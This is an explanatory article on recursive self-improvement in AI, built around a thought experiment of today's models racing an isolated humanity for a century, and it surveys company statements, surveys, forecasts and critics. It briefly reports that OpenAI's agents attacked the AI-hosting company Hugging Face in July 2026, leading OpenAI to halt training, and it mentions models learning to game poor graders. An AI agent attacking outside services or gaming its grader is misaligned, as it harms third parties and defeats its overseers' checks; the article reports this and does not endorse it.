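# Can today's AI improve itself, and who would win a hundred-year technology race with humanity?

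## Self-improvement and the rules of a hundred-year race

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better system, which is then better at building the next one. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and during 2026 several of the largest AI companies began to describe it as within their reach. A common reply is that present AI systems cannot advance without human help. That reply suggests a thought experiment in which humanity and today's AI develop technology separately for a hundred years, and the results are then compared. If AI depends on people for every advance, humanity should win easily.

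Whether today's AI would win depends a good deal on what "today's AI" means. A trained model is a file of numbers, which would be unchanged after a century on a disk if the disk survived. A company such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets better at building AI every year, and its models do a growing share of the work, but many people work there too. The more interesting cases lie in between, such as thousands of running copies of a model with the use of a data centre. "Improve" is also ambiguous, since researchers use it both for a model that polishes a paragraph and for one that designs its own replacement.

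### How a frontier model is made

Today's most capable AI systems are called frontier models, and most are large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights in stages, and people make choices at each stage.

Engineers first collect text, computer code and images from the web, books and paid suppliers. They remove duplicates and rubbish, then decide how much of each kind of data to include and how much text written by earlier models to add.

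The next stage is pretraining, in which the network receives a passage and predicts the next token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of tokens for weeks or months. The network picks up grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict. People decide how large the network is, how its parts connect, how much compute (computing power) the run may use, and what to do if it goes wrong halfway. They test most of these choices on small versions, since a full run costs too much to repeat.

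Pretraining produces a network that continues text, and reinforcement learning then trains it to carry out tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader might be a test suite that runs the model's code, a proof checker, another model, or a person comparing two answers. Someone has to supply the tasks and choose the grader, and if the grader is poor, the model learns to score well without learning to do the tasks well.

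Staff then evaluate the model by testing its skills and looking for dangerous abilities or behaviour. After that, the developer decides whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back. In practice, the stages overlap, and testing continues throughout training.

Each finished model depends on a much larger body of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of work inside the company, describes a chain of steps in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge whatever works into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. According to OpenAI, people still choose the research goals, pick which ideas and findings to follow up, and make the final decisions on enlarging, halting or releasing a system. OpenAI used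 its power to halt work after its agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

Some of these decisions are much harder to hand over than others. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* illustrates the range with the tasks that employees receive as they gain experience. A newcomer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced employee finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic, Claude can now find its own method for a loosely specified problem but still falls well short at choosing the goal. The missing skill is usually called research taste, which means knowing which problems and experiments are worth the effort.

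A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. A chatbot can seem to learn a user's preferences because it receives the whole conversation so far as input, so earlier remarks affect later answers. When the conversation ends, anything the model worked out is lost unless other software saved notes to a file. Researchers are experimenting with test-time training, which updates the weights while the model is in use, but those updates usually last only for the session. The standard way to give a model lasting new abilities is still another round of training.

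### Four things that share a name

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds many terms (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) used for very different ambitions. It sorts the work by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. Analyzing the hundred-year race requires distinguishing four cases.

The mildest form of self-improvement is revising an answer. A model writes a draft, is asked to find faults in it, and writes another. Its weights don't change, so the gain ends with the task. The gain is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite an influential early result that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision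 mostly improved fluency, style and terminology and did less for accuracy of meaning. Revision works much better with a checker, such as a program that runs the code or a solver that tests the plan, and most new systems now use one.

A model can also rewrite its scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. (Chen and colleagues call this the harness.) Because a scaffold consists of text and code, a model with permission to edit files can reword its own instructions, add a tool, or store a method that worked so that the next run starts with it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent rewrites its own code and tests the new versions. Unlike a second draft, these changes accumulate. But the underlying model stays the same, and a better scaffold can only partly make up for the gaps in knowledge and judgement that its training left.

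Training a successor produces new weights, and this kind of improvement can become fully recursive. Today's models write code for training the next model, generate some of its data, grade its attempts and monitor its training runs, while people choose the goals and judge the results. If the successor does the same work better, the result is assisted self-improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that a modest form of this has been under way for years, since people have been using one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

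If people are removed from that loop, it becomes autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems train their successors and humans supply no ideas, decisions or checks. Anthropic reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for something close to this, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet."

In nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic signal such as a test result guides the improvement while people audit the outcome. Work with no human check is scarce in every category. Chen and colleagues caution that outsiders know only what the frontier laboratories publish about their practice, so secrecy may explain some of the scarcity.

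Their survey also distinguishes bounded from open-ended self-improvement, a difference that matters a great deal over a hundred years. Bounded self-improvement works toward a fixed measure set from outside, such as passing certain tests or running a program faster. Eventually the system scores as high as it can and the gains stop. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the measure. Someone or something has to notice that the old test no longer distinguishes good from better, then decide what to test next. At present people do that. A century is long enough to exhaust any set of tests the AI side could bring along, so without people it would have to create new ones and have some way to judge whether they were any good.

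### From Good's machine to the laboratories

The classic form of the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In Good (1962), it is still a story in which people build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. An explosive development in science follows, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

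In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Those could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

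The deduction starts from a machine that already beats everybody at design, which no one claims for today's systems, so it explains little about how a weaker system might get there. It also doesn't specify how much better each new machine is or how long it takes to design. If each is only slightly better than the last, or takes ten times as long to design, progress would be too slow to count as an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to bring Good's idea into modern AI safety research, addressed this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by recasting the argument as a question about how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. By then the sudden version of the scenario already had a nickname, "foom", which Der Spiegel (2026) dates to 2008.

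Recursive self-improvement was long a subject for theorists, until language models began to write working software. Anthropic's essay describes the company's history in stages. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote all the code. Then chatbots supplied snippets, then agents edited whole files, and now agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", is dated 20XX. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread quickly on social media after the essay came out. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory with the initials RSI in its name.

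By November, Anthropic was using the phrase with investors. Willison (2026), a software developer, transcribed the video that the company made for them ahead of its share offering. One passage describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let Anthropic train an equally good model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of compute do the work of 100. Anthropic said it believed such discoveries could come even faster as it approached recursive self-improvement, because Claude would be able to make them entirely by itself. This is a prediction, and a company raising money has reasons to be optimistic.

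Companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some count any contribution from AI to improving a model, as the Los Angeles Times article explains, while others require AI to do the whole job alone. Willison defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors", which has already happened. OpenAI treats it as a matter of degree. It reports progress toward recursive self-improvement and uses "full RSI" for the far end, which it says it does not yet know how to reach safely. In September it announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions and experiment with less human input, which still implies some.

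Two remarks from 2026 show how easily the different meanings of self-improvement can be confused. In March Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated. In June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used almost the same words in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026): each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement". Musk was describing an existing process that still involved people, while Clark was describing a possible future one that would not.

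Der Spiegel's claim that AI models have so far improved only with external input, such as training data, is a little too strict. Chen and colleagues cover methods that start with only a base model, which sets its own problems and trains on its own attempts at them. People still choose the method, though, and decide what to do with the result.

### The rules of the race

The hundred-year race is a thought experiment, so its rules have to be chosen. The rules here aim to separate whether AI can think for itself from whether it can do physical tasks, such as changing a fuse.

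Both sides start with everything known today, then work apart for 100 years without trading or communicating. The AI side gets the strongest models of late 2026, with their weights, the code and data that produced them, and a scaffold that keeps them running around the clock. It also gets one standing instruction, to advance technology as far as possible, because a language model does nothing until it receives some input. It may then retrain its models, replace them or switch to a different approach, and whatever it builds counts as part of the AI side.

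The human side consists of everyone else, with their universities, factories and ordinary computers. It has none of today's AI models and may not build AI unless a version of the race allows it. This deprives humanity of a useful tool, but without the restriction human engineers would rebuild the other contestant. The race would then compare AI alone with AI and people together, which is a much easier question.

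Each side's score depends on the technology it can make and operate in year 100. Software and mathematics count. A blueprint for a fusion reactor counts for little if its owner cannot build one, and a side that has stopped functioning by then scores nothing.

Three versions differ in what the AI side has besides its models.

In version A, AI gets today's data centres as they stand and no human labour. Nobody replaces a failed power supply, delivers fuel or repairs the cooling. The quality of the models' ideas matters only if the machines keep running. Whether they would is a question about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that, with the machines it runs, could maintain and expand itself if every human were gone.

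Version B adds caretakers, who supply the AI side with power and chips and carry out laboratory work on its instructions, but contribute no ideas. They may follow any procedure that exists today, so a chip factory can go on making current chips, but a new design or process has to come from the AI. This boundary is hard to enforce. A technician who mentions that a sample looks contaminated has made a scientific contribution, and research depends on many small remarks of that kind. Under a strict reading of the rule, caretakers report only what they were asked to measure. Of the three versions, B comes closest to what people usually mean by the claim that AI cannot advance without human help, because it excludes human thinking but still allows physical labor.

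In version C, there are no caretakers, but the AI side starts with robots and factories that can do the physical work people do in version B, including making more robots. No such machines exist today. Assuming them removes the objection that software can't do physical work, and leaves the question of what today's models would do with the machines.

In every version of the race, no human chooses the AI side's goals after the start or judges its results. Evidence that AI makes human researchers faster therefore bears on the race only indirectly, because the AI would no longer be working with them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that if humans were like current AIs, they could manage narrow parts of founding and running a company, but some intelligent non-human entity, perhaps angels, would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project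 together, as humans now do for AI. Real humans have built businesses and gone to the Moon without angels. Byrnes takes this as a sign that AI of full human generality does not exist yet, and he expects that a different kind of algorithm will one day need people as little as people need angels.

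## The case that today's AI cannot advance without people

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it "nonsense" to think that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), he argues that a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, is less dismissive. According to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he said in October 2026 that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, although AI already helps Google's researchers build its next models.

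The argument that AI depends on people combines points from several authors. Models do not retain what they learn from their own work. People choose the problems and decide what counts as progress. Copies of a model share its blind spots, and the gains so far have been piecemeal. An AI left alone would therefore run out of ideas within its reach and stall, while humanity kept advancing.

### Why an AI left alone would stall

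A graduate student who spends a month on a failed experiment becomes a slightly better researcher, but a language model that does the same work ends the month with the same weights. Even the podcaster Patel (2026), who predicts superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but cannot edit his videos. In June 2025 he had already called continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, "a huge bottleneck".

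A scaffold can save notes for the next run, but notes only partly solve the problem. Chen and colleagues describe "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next without the system accumulating knowledge of method. A research group with this problem would get better results without getting better at research, and recursive self-improvement depends on getting better at research.

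Even with better memory, AI systems would still need a way to choose what to work on. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* says that today's systems rely on humans to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes are genuine progress. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026), people set the problem even in a project that Anthropic presented as the first open-ended research its agents had run from start to finish.

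Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many successes of automated research are a kind of hill-climbing, in which the system makes a change, measures a score, and keeps the change if the score went up. Hill-climbing works only when somebody has supplied the score, and it cannot pick the candidate hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and it is time to start again. Their own tests fit this account, since agents did all the engineering but wrote two papers that expert reviewers rejected. Chen and colleagues divide the missing skill into choosing which things deserve judging and then judging whether a result is good. Better automatic checkers help with the judging but do little for the choice.

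Cindy Wu, a critic whose comment Patel answers, raises a related objection. She argues that people must define a metric before a system can climb it, and that most of the work in building general AI is turning fuzzy concepts into measures a system can climb without cheating. Patel replies that good general measures already exist, such as a model's error in predicting text that its developers kept out of training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that a real advance improves results on many measures at once, as when the transformer, a network design invented for translation, turned out to be good at generating images too. This is a fair answer for the next few years, and the AI side of the race would still have all those measures.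 But people devised them, and Patel doesn't show that an AI could devise new ones when these can no longer distinguish better systems from good ones.

Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on technology, doubts that thousands of copies of a model could solve the problem by dividing the work and criticising one another. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he points out that the agents in a swarm are many instances of the same training. He compares a closed loop of them to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it breaks up into noise. The translation study in the survey by Chen and colleagues is a small-scale example. Models revising a draft pulled the text toward their own habits and did not correct the draft's actual errors. On a larger scale, Chen and colleagues list loops that confirm their own errors and models that lose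 variety when they train on AI output.

However, these blind spots are only partial. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, a copy of the model acting as referee found many of the faults the human experts later found, and the copy doing the research responded by adding caveats. Salvaggio himself says that supplying diverse input is "not an impossible task". The AI side would also have models from several companies, though their training data overlap heavily.

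John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, said in an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that years of attempts to have AI models train and improve new systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. A typical example is A-Evolve-Training, a system described by Live Science. Over four rounds, it tried training techniques on a language model with 30 billion weights, used each round's results to plan the next, and modestly raised the model's test scores. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, disagrees with Thickstun. He believes companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps, and cites Anthropic's charts of the growing share of research that AI carries out. Those charts are weak evidence for his conclusion, because AI could take over more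 of the existing kind of work without producing a leap.

Much of the field's progress has depended on these leaps. Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research laboratory, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI to do research with people, not to replace them. They trace past breakthroughs to pairs of new data and new methods. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was paired with AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images. Text from the web was paired with ever larger transformers, examples of properly followed instructions with training on human preferences, and collections of checkable reasoning problems with reinforcement learning that rewards verifiable answers. Each time, people had to gather the data and work through many dead ends. Weston and Foerster think further breakthroughs of this size are still missing,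 and an AI working alone would have to find them.

Salvaggio argues that training on verifiable answers explains much of the recent jump in models' coding and mathematics. He concludes that strong results in those subjects don't show that models are advancing in the other abilities that research requires.

Patel has some evidence that leaps matter less than this history suggests. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from more careful filtering and more useful synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other subjects, and an AI side could plausibly continue it for a long time. But the comparison covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the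 gains from reinforcement learning.

In the strongest version of the case, therefore, the AI side would make a good deal of early progress. It would write faster code, clean its data, improve its scaffolds and prove many theorems. Then it would run out of things to tune and have no way to find a new direction.

### What a century does for humanity

The AI side would probably lead in software and mathematics early in the race, because its copies run day and night. But this lead would matter little if humanity kept advancing for the whole century and the AI did not.

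The last hundred years give some idea of what people can do without language models. In 1926 nobody had a transistor, a nuclear reactor or an antibiotic drug, and nobody knew the structure of DNA. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but the stock of knowledge has grown as each generation inherits it, adds to it and passes it on. Anthropologists call this process cumulative culture.

People also correct one another. Weston and Foerster emphasise that science advances when researchers publish reproducible results, so that others can check them or build on them. Other researchers often studied under different teachers, prefer a rival theory, and stand to gain by finding a mistake. Copies of one model lack most of that variety. Societies also change how they find things out. Medicine adopted the randomised clinical trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, only after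 the Second World War, and then discarded many treatments that doctors had trusted. A list of measures fixed in 1926 would not have captured that change.

One objection is that human knowledge grew while human brains stayed the same, so a model with fixed weights might also advance by writing papers for its copies to read, starting with most of the human written record. The best reply is that such a model is more like a brain that cannot form new memories than like a normal human brain. A scientist spends decades acquiring skills that never reach a textbook, and each generation brings in people with no stake in the old ideas. A model with fixed weights can add to its knowledge only through written records, and has to reread the relevant ones each time it starts work.

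This reply explains why the AI side might hit a ceiling, but humanity wins only if that ceiling is low enough to pass within the hundred years. Suppose humanity advances at its usual pace. If the AI side stalls after making as much progress as people would make in 40 years, humanity catches up in year 40, with 60 years left. If it stalls only after 150 years' worth of progress, humanity is still behind when the race ends. Evidence that models depend on people helps determine whether there is a ceiling, but hardly helps estimate how high it is.

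### From "cannot now" to "could not in a century"

Bentley, Pichai, Thickstun, Salvaggio, Kapoor and his colleagues, and Weston and Foerster were discussing self-improvement or AI research, not a contest with an isolated humanity. The prediction that humanity would win the hundred-year race is an inference from their views, and some of them hold other views that count against it.

Weston and Foerster distinguish most clearly between today's AI and future AI. They write that AI is "not mature enough yet to fully self-improve", but that AI systems "in the long run will surpass humans in all task metrics". Patel has held a similar pair of opinions. The subtitle of an essay that Grilo (2026) reposted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* described him as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". Kirgis and colleagues limit their conclusion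 to today's frontier models and plan to repeat the tests with newer ones.

Other doubters also leave the long run open. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote, Narayanan (2026), one of Kapoor's co-authors, gave reasons not to worry much about recursive self-improvement. But he defended his view of AI as a "normal technology" only "unless/until there's a discontinuity". O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes him as expecting recursive self-improvement, "if that were to happen", to follow the familiar pattern in which new abilities spread slowly through the economy. This prediction is about the effects of self-improvement, and it allows for AI doing the research. The economics writer Noah Smith is agnostic about a sudden intelligence explosion, but in his preface to Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* he expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" with or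 without one.

A small chance of success each year also adds up over a century. If an isolated AI side had a 1% chance each year of overcoming whatever was holding it back, its chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a 0.1% chance each year, it would be about 10%. No one knows the real yearly chance, and a week-long test could not distinguish these cases from each other or from zero.

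That calculation assumes that each year brings an independent chance of success, which is the assumption challenged by the argument about shared blind spots. If no copy of the model would ever think of the necessary idea, a hundred years of attempts would fail just as one would. Defenders of the dependence view need something like this stronger claim, because the failures to date, however many, are also consistent with success being merely rare.

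A forecast that AI will overtake human researchers also does not show that it would win the race. Most people who expect AI to overtake them assume that humans will keep improving it until it does. Weston and Foerster recommend that humans stay involved in this way. In the race, that help stops on the first day. So AI could surpass everyone by 2040 in the real world even if the models of late 2026, sealed off with their data centres, would never get there. The outcome of the race depends on whether those models are already good enough to make the remaining improvements themselves. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that people may hand over the work so gradually that there is never an obvious "last" model built by humans. Real development may never have the cut-off that the race imposes, and the result could change if the race began two years later.

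### Frozen weights and trained successors

The argument that today's AI depends on people is strongest if its weights stay frozen. The AI side would then have the same skills and research taste in year 100 as in year 1. It could write better tools and keep better notes, but every copy would use them with the same judgement.

However, the rules allow the AI side to train successors, which weakens several steps of the argument. A model that cannot remember a failed experiment can put a record of it into the next model's training data. A group of near-identical copies can train models on different data or with different methods to create some of the variety it lacks. Bentley's argument that AI needs better hardware and real-world testing is also somewhat weaker in versions B and C of the race, which include caretakers or robots that can build equipment and run experiments.

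AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, shows that a closed loop can work. It learned without records of human games by playing itself millions of times, and according to Scientific American, within days it could beat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the best human players. Its weights changed as it learned, and its games did not degrade into the noise Salvaggio describes. But people had designed its learning method, and the rules of Go determined who won each game, so it never had to judge its own progress or decide what was worth attempting.

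Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works best where the checking is strictest. They rank the available signals from formal verifiers, such as programs that check proofs, down to a model's opinion of its own work. Technology falls between these extremes. Caretakers could report whether a new battery holds its charge, for example, so the AI side would often have an objective external check. Such tests are slower and more expensive than a game of Go, and each one covers only what somebody chose to test. If training is allowed, the case for dependence on people therefore rests mainly on research taste, the ability to choose good questions. That case requires showing that today's models could not train a successor with better taste than their own, even with a century of such results to learn from.

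## The case that AI has begun to improve itself and would win

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark) gives two answers to the objection that AI lacks research taste. The first is that taste might be "just another AI capability", which models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. The second is that even if models never acquire taste, a few people could direct so many of them that AI research would keep accelerating. The second answer doesn't apply to the hundred-year race, because the AI side has no human directors and would have to develop taste on its own or do without it.

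### How the loop would close

AI research is mostly software work. Making the chips takes factories, but a system with a skilled person's ability to use a computer could do nearly everything else, from writing experiment code to reading the results. Getting better at programming, unlike getting better at chemistry, therefore makes a model better at building its successor.

Models already do a large share of this work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Models can also finish increasingly long tasks alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. Favaro and Clark put the horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a Claude model a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year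 after that. If the trend holds, they expect that in 2027 models will manage tasks that take a person weeks.

As models take over more tasks, the next model should arrive sooner and take over more again. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits the gain. If people still do a fraction *h* of the work at their old speed, research can run at most 1/*h* times as fast as before, even if AI does the rest instantly. Automating half the work at most doubles the pace, automating 95% allows up to 20 times the pace, and automating 97.5% allows up to 40 times. Years of automation could therefore produce little visible acceleration, with most of the speed-up coming as AI takes over the last human tasks.

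Anthropic has already met this limit, according to Favaro and Clark. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. Now an automated reviewer, also Claude, reads each proposed change before it goes in. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Other reviewers would still have had to catch the rest, but people who think the self-improvement loop is closing expect every remaining human task to be automated too, since whatever holds up the rest of the work is the obvious thing to automate next.

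Deciding what to try next will probably be among the last of these tasks. To see whether Claude is getting better at it, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 won 64%. These percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good move, the models had a better idea only about 20% of the time.

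In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, mentioned a related result from preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Both results concern choices that people could check fairly soon. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. The tests may therefore overstate progress at choosing a line of research that takes ten years to produce results.

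Favaro and Clark add that AI research seldom depends on brilliant ideas. They say that ideas as big as the transformer or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. This is a reason to expect fast progress over the next two or three years, but a weaker reason for confidence over a hundred. If a big idea arrives every five years, there will be twenty in a century, and a side that missed them all could fall far behind.

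### Copies and speed

Educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years and produces one researcher. Training a model is also expensive, but afterwards its owner can run as many copies as the chips allow, and each copy starts with everything the model learned.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, gives an older estimate of how many copies could run. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it. For a model that could do any intellectual work a person can do from a computer, the post estimates several hundred million copies running for about a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then look for ways to run on less compute, so that more of them fit on the same chips.

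The estimate assumed that such a model would arrive around 2036, and it relied on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's projections of training and running costs. Today's agents can do less, but they cost much less than a researcher. In one Anthropic safety project, agents used about $18,000 of compute over 800 hours of work, or roughly $22 an hour. Agents can also be faster. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days.

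More researchers don't produce proportionally more research if they all need the same equipment. Chips running copies of the model can't run experiments at the same time. Pachocki thinks that computing power has driven most of the progress in AI, and he sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while building larger systems. If he is right, a huge population of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lack the main driver of past progress.

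METR looked for shortages of this kind when it investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its finding that no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or chips for experiments was likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR also said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times and that it was not confident in its current view. Outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The finding also covers only one year of a hundred-year race, and Anthropic was buying chips from the rest of the world at the time.

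### From ten-year projects to hundred-year ones

Some forecasters expect that once the time horizon is long enough, it will jump to any length. An AI that could match skilled people on every project of up to ten years would be able to plan, notice its mistakes, change course and keep track of what it had done. It is hard to name another skill it would need for a hundred-year project. Going from one-hour to ten-hour projects, by contrast, requires abilities that hardly matter in the shorter ones, such as knowing which parts are really finished. If each doubling of the horizon requires fewer new skills than the one before, and models acquire skills at a steady rate, each doubling should also take less time.

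Jumping straight from ten-year projects to hundred-year ones would save about 13 months at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. That is a lot to someone forecasting 2029 but almost nothing in a race that lasts a century. Having each doubling come quicker than the last would matter more, because it would also shorten the time needed to reach ten-year projects. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. If a working year has 2,000 hours, a ten-year project is about ten doublings beyond that, or some three and a half years at the recent rate.

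One objection is that skills come in degrees. A model might be 60% as good as a person at planning this year and 70% as good next year, without acquiring a last missing skill at any particular moment. The measure is also hard to interpret for very long tasks, because METR bases a task's length on the time taken by people who succeeded at it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but mathematicians in general could not have done so, since many excellent ones had tried and failed. An AI with an even chance of solving such problems would already be better than nearly all mathematicians. Human-level ability may therefore correspond to a finite time horizon, which the trend could reach without a jump.

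A jump in the measured horizon might not mean a jump in the underlying ability. If chess programs had been rated by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat them, the rating would have risen steadily for years. It would then have become infinite soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, because no amount of thinking would have been enough, even though the programs were still improving gradually.

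A longer horizon can't drive the improvement. The horizon lengthens because the model has got better at its work, and a sudden jump in the number would not make its next experiment run any faster. Critics of one forecast pointed out that its curve, read literally, had the horizon growing by a hundred orders of magnitude within nanoseconds in 2029, and no computer could do useful research in that time. An AI with a hundred-year horizon also wouldn't finish hundred-year projects overnight, because the comparison allows it a similar amount of time to work. People who expect a jump can still treat the horizon as a sign of how capable models are, but they need separate evidence of how quickly capable models would improve.

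The AI Futures Project has largely come to agree with this view. In August it said that its method based on time horizons had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knew which horizon, if any finite one, would mean that AI could fully automate coding. Its members now give more weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

### Who expects what, and when

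Favaro and Clark think AI development is probably heading for a stage where machines do most of the work and people still set the direction. They consider a stall unlikely, and they call full recursive self-improvement plausible but "not inevitable". Clark said in Axios that systems able to build their own successors could come "in the near future". Pachocki has a "strong expectation", based on results inside OpenAI, that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He gives no date but expects systems of the next few years to increasingly drive their own development.

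Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI has begun to improve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was proposing legal speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

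The AI Futures Project publishes the reasoning behind its dates. In his August estimates, which use the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the current speed-up for software engineers at 2 times and guessed that it would have to reach about 20 times before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The method tracks the speed-up minus 1, which would have to grow from 1 to about 19. That takes a little over four doublings, and at his estimate of five months each, the milestone would come in spring 2028.

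Three months later the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Most of their simpler methods put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while a version of their full model gives a median of February 2027.

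The main cause of the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

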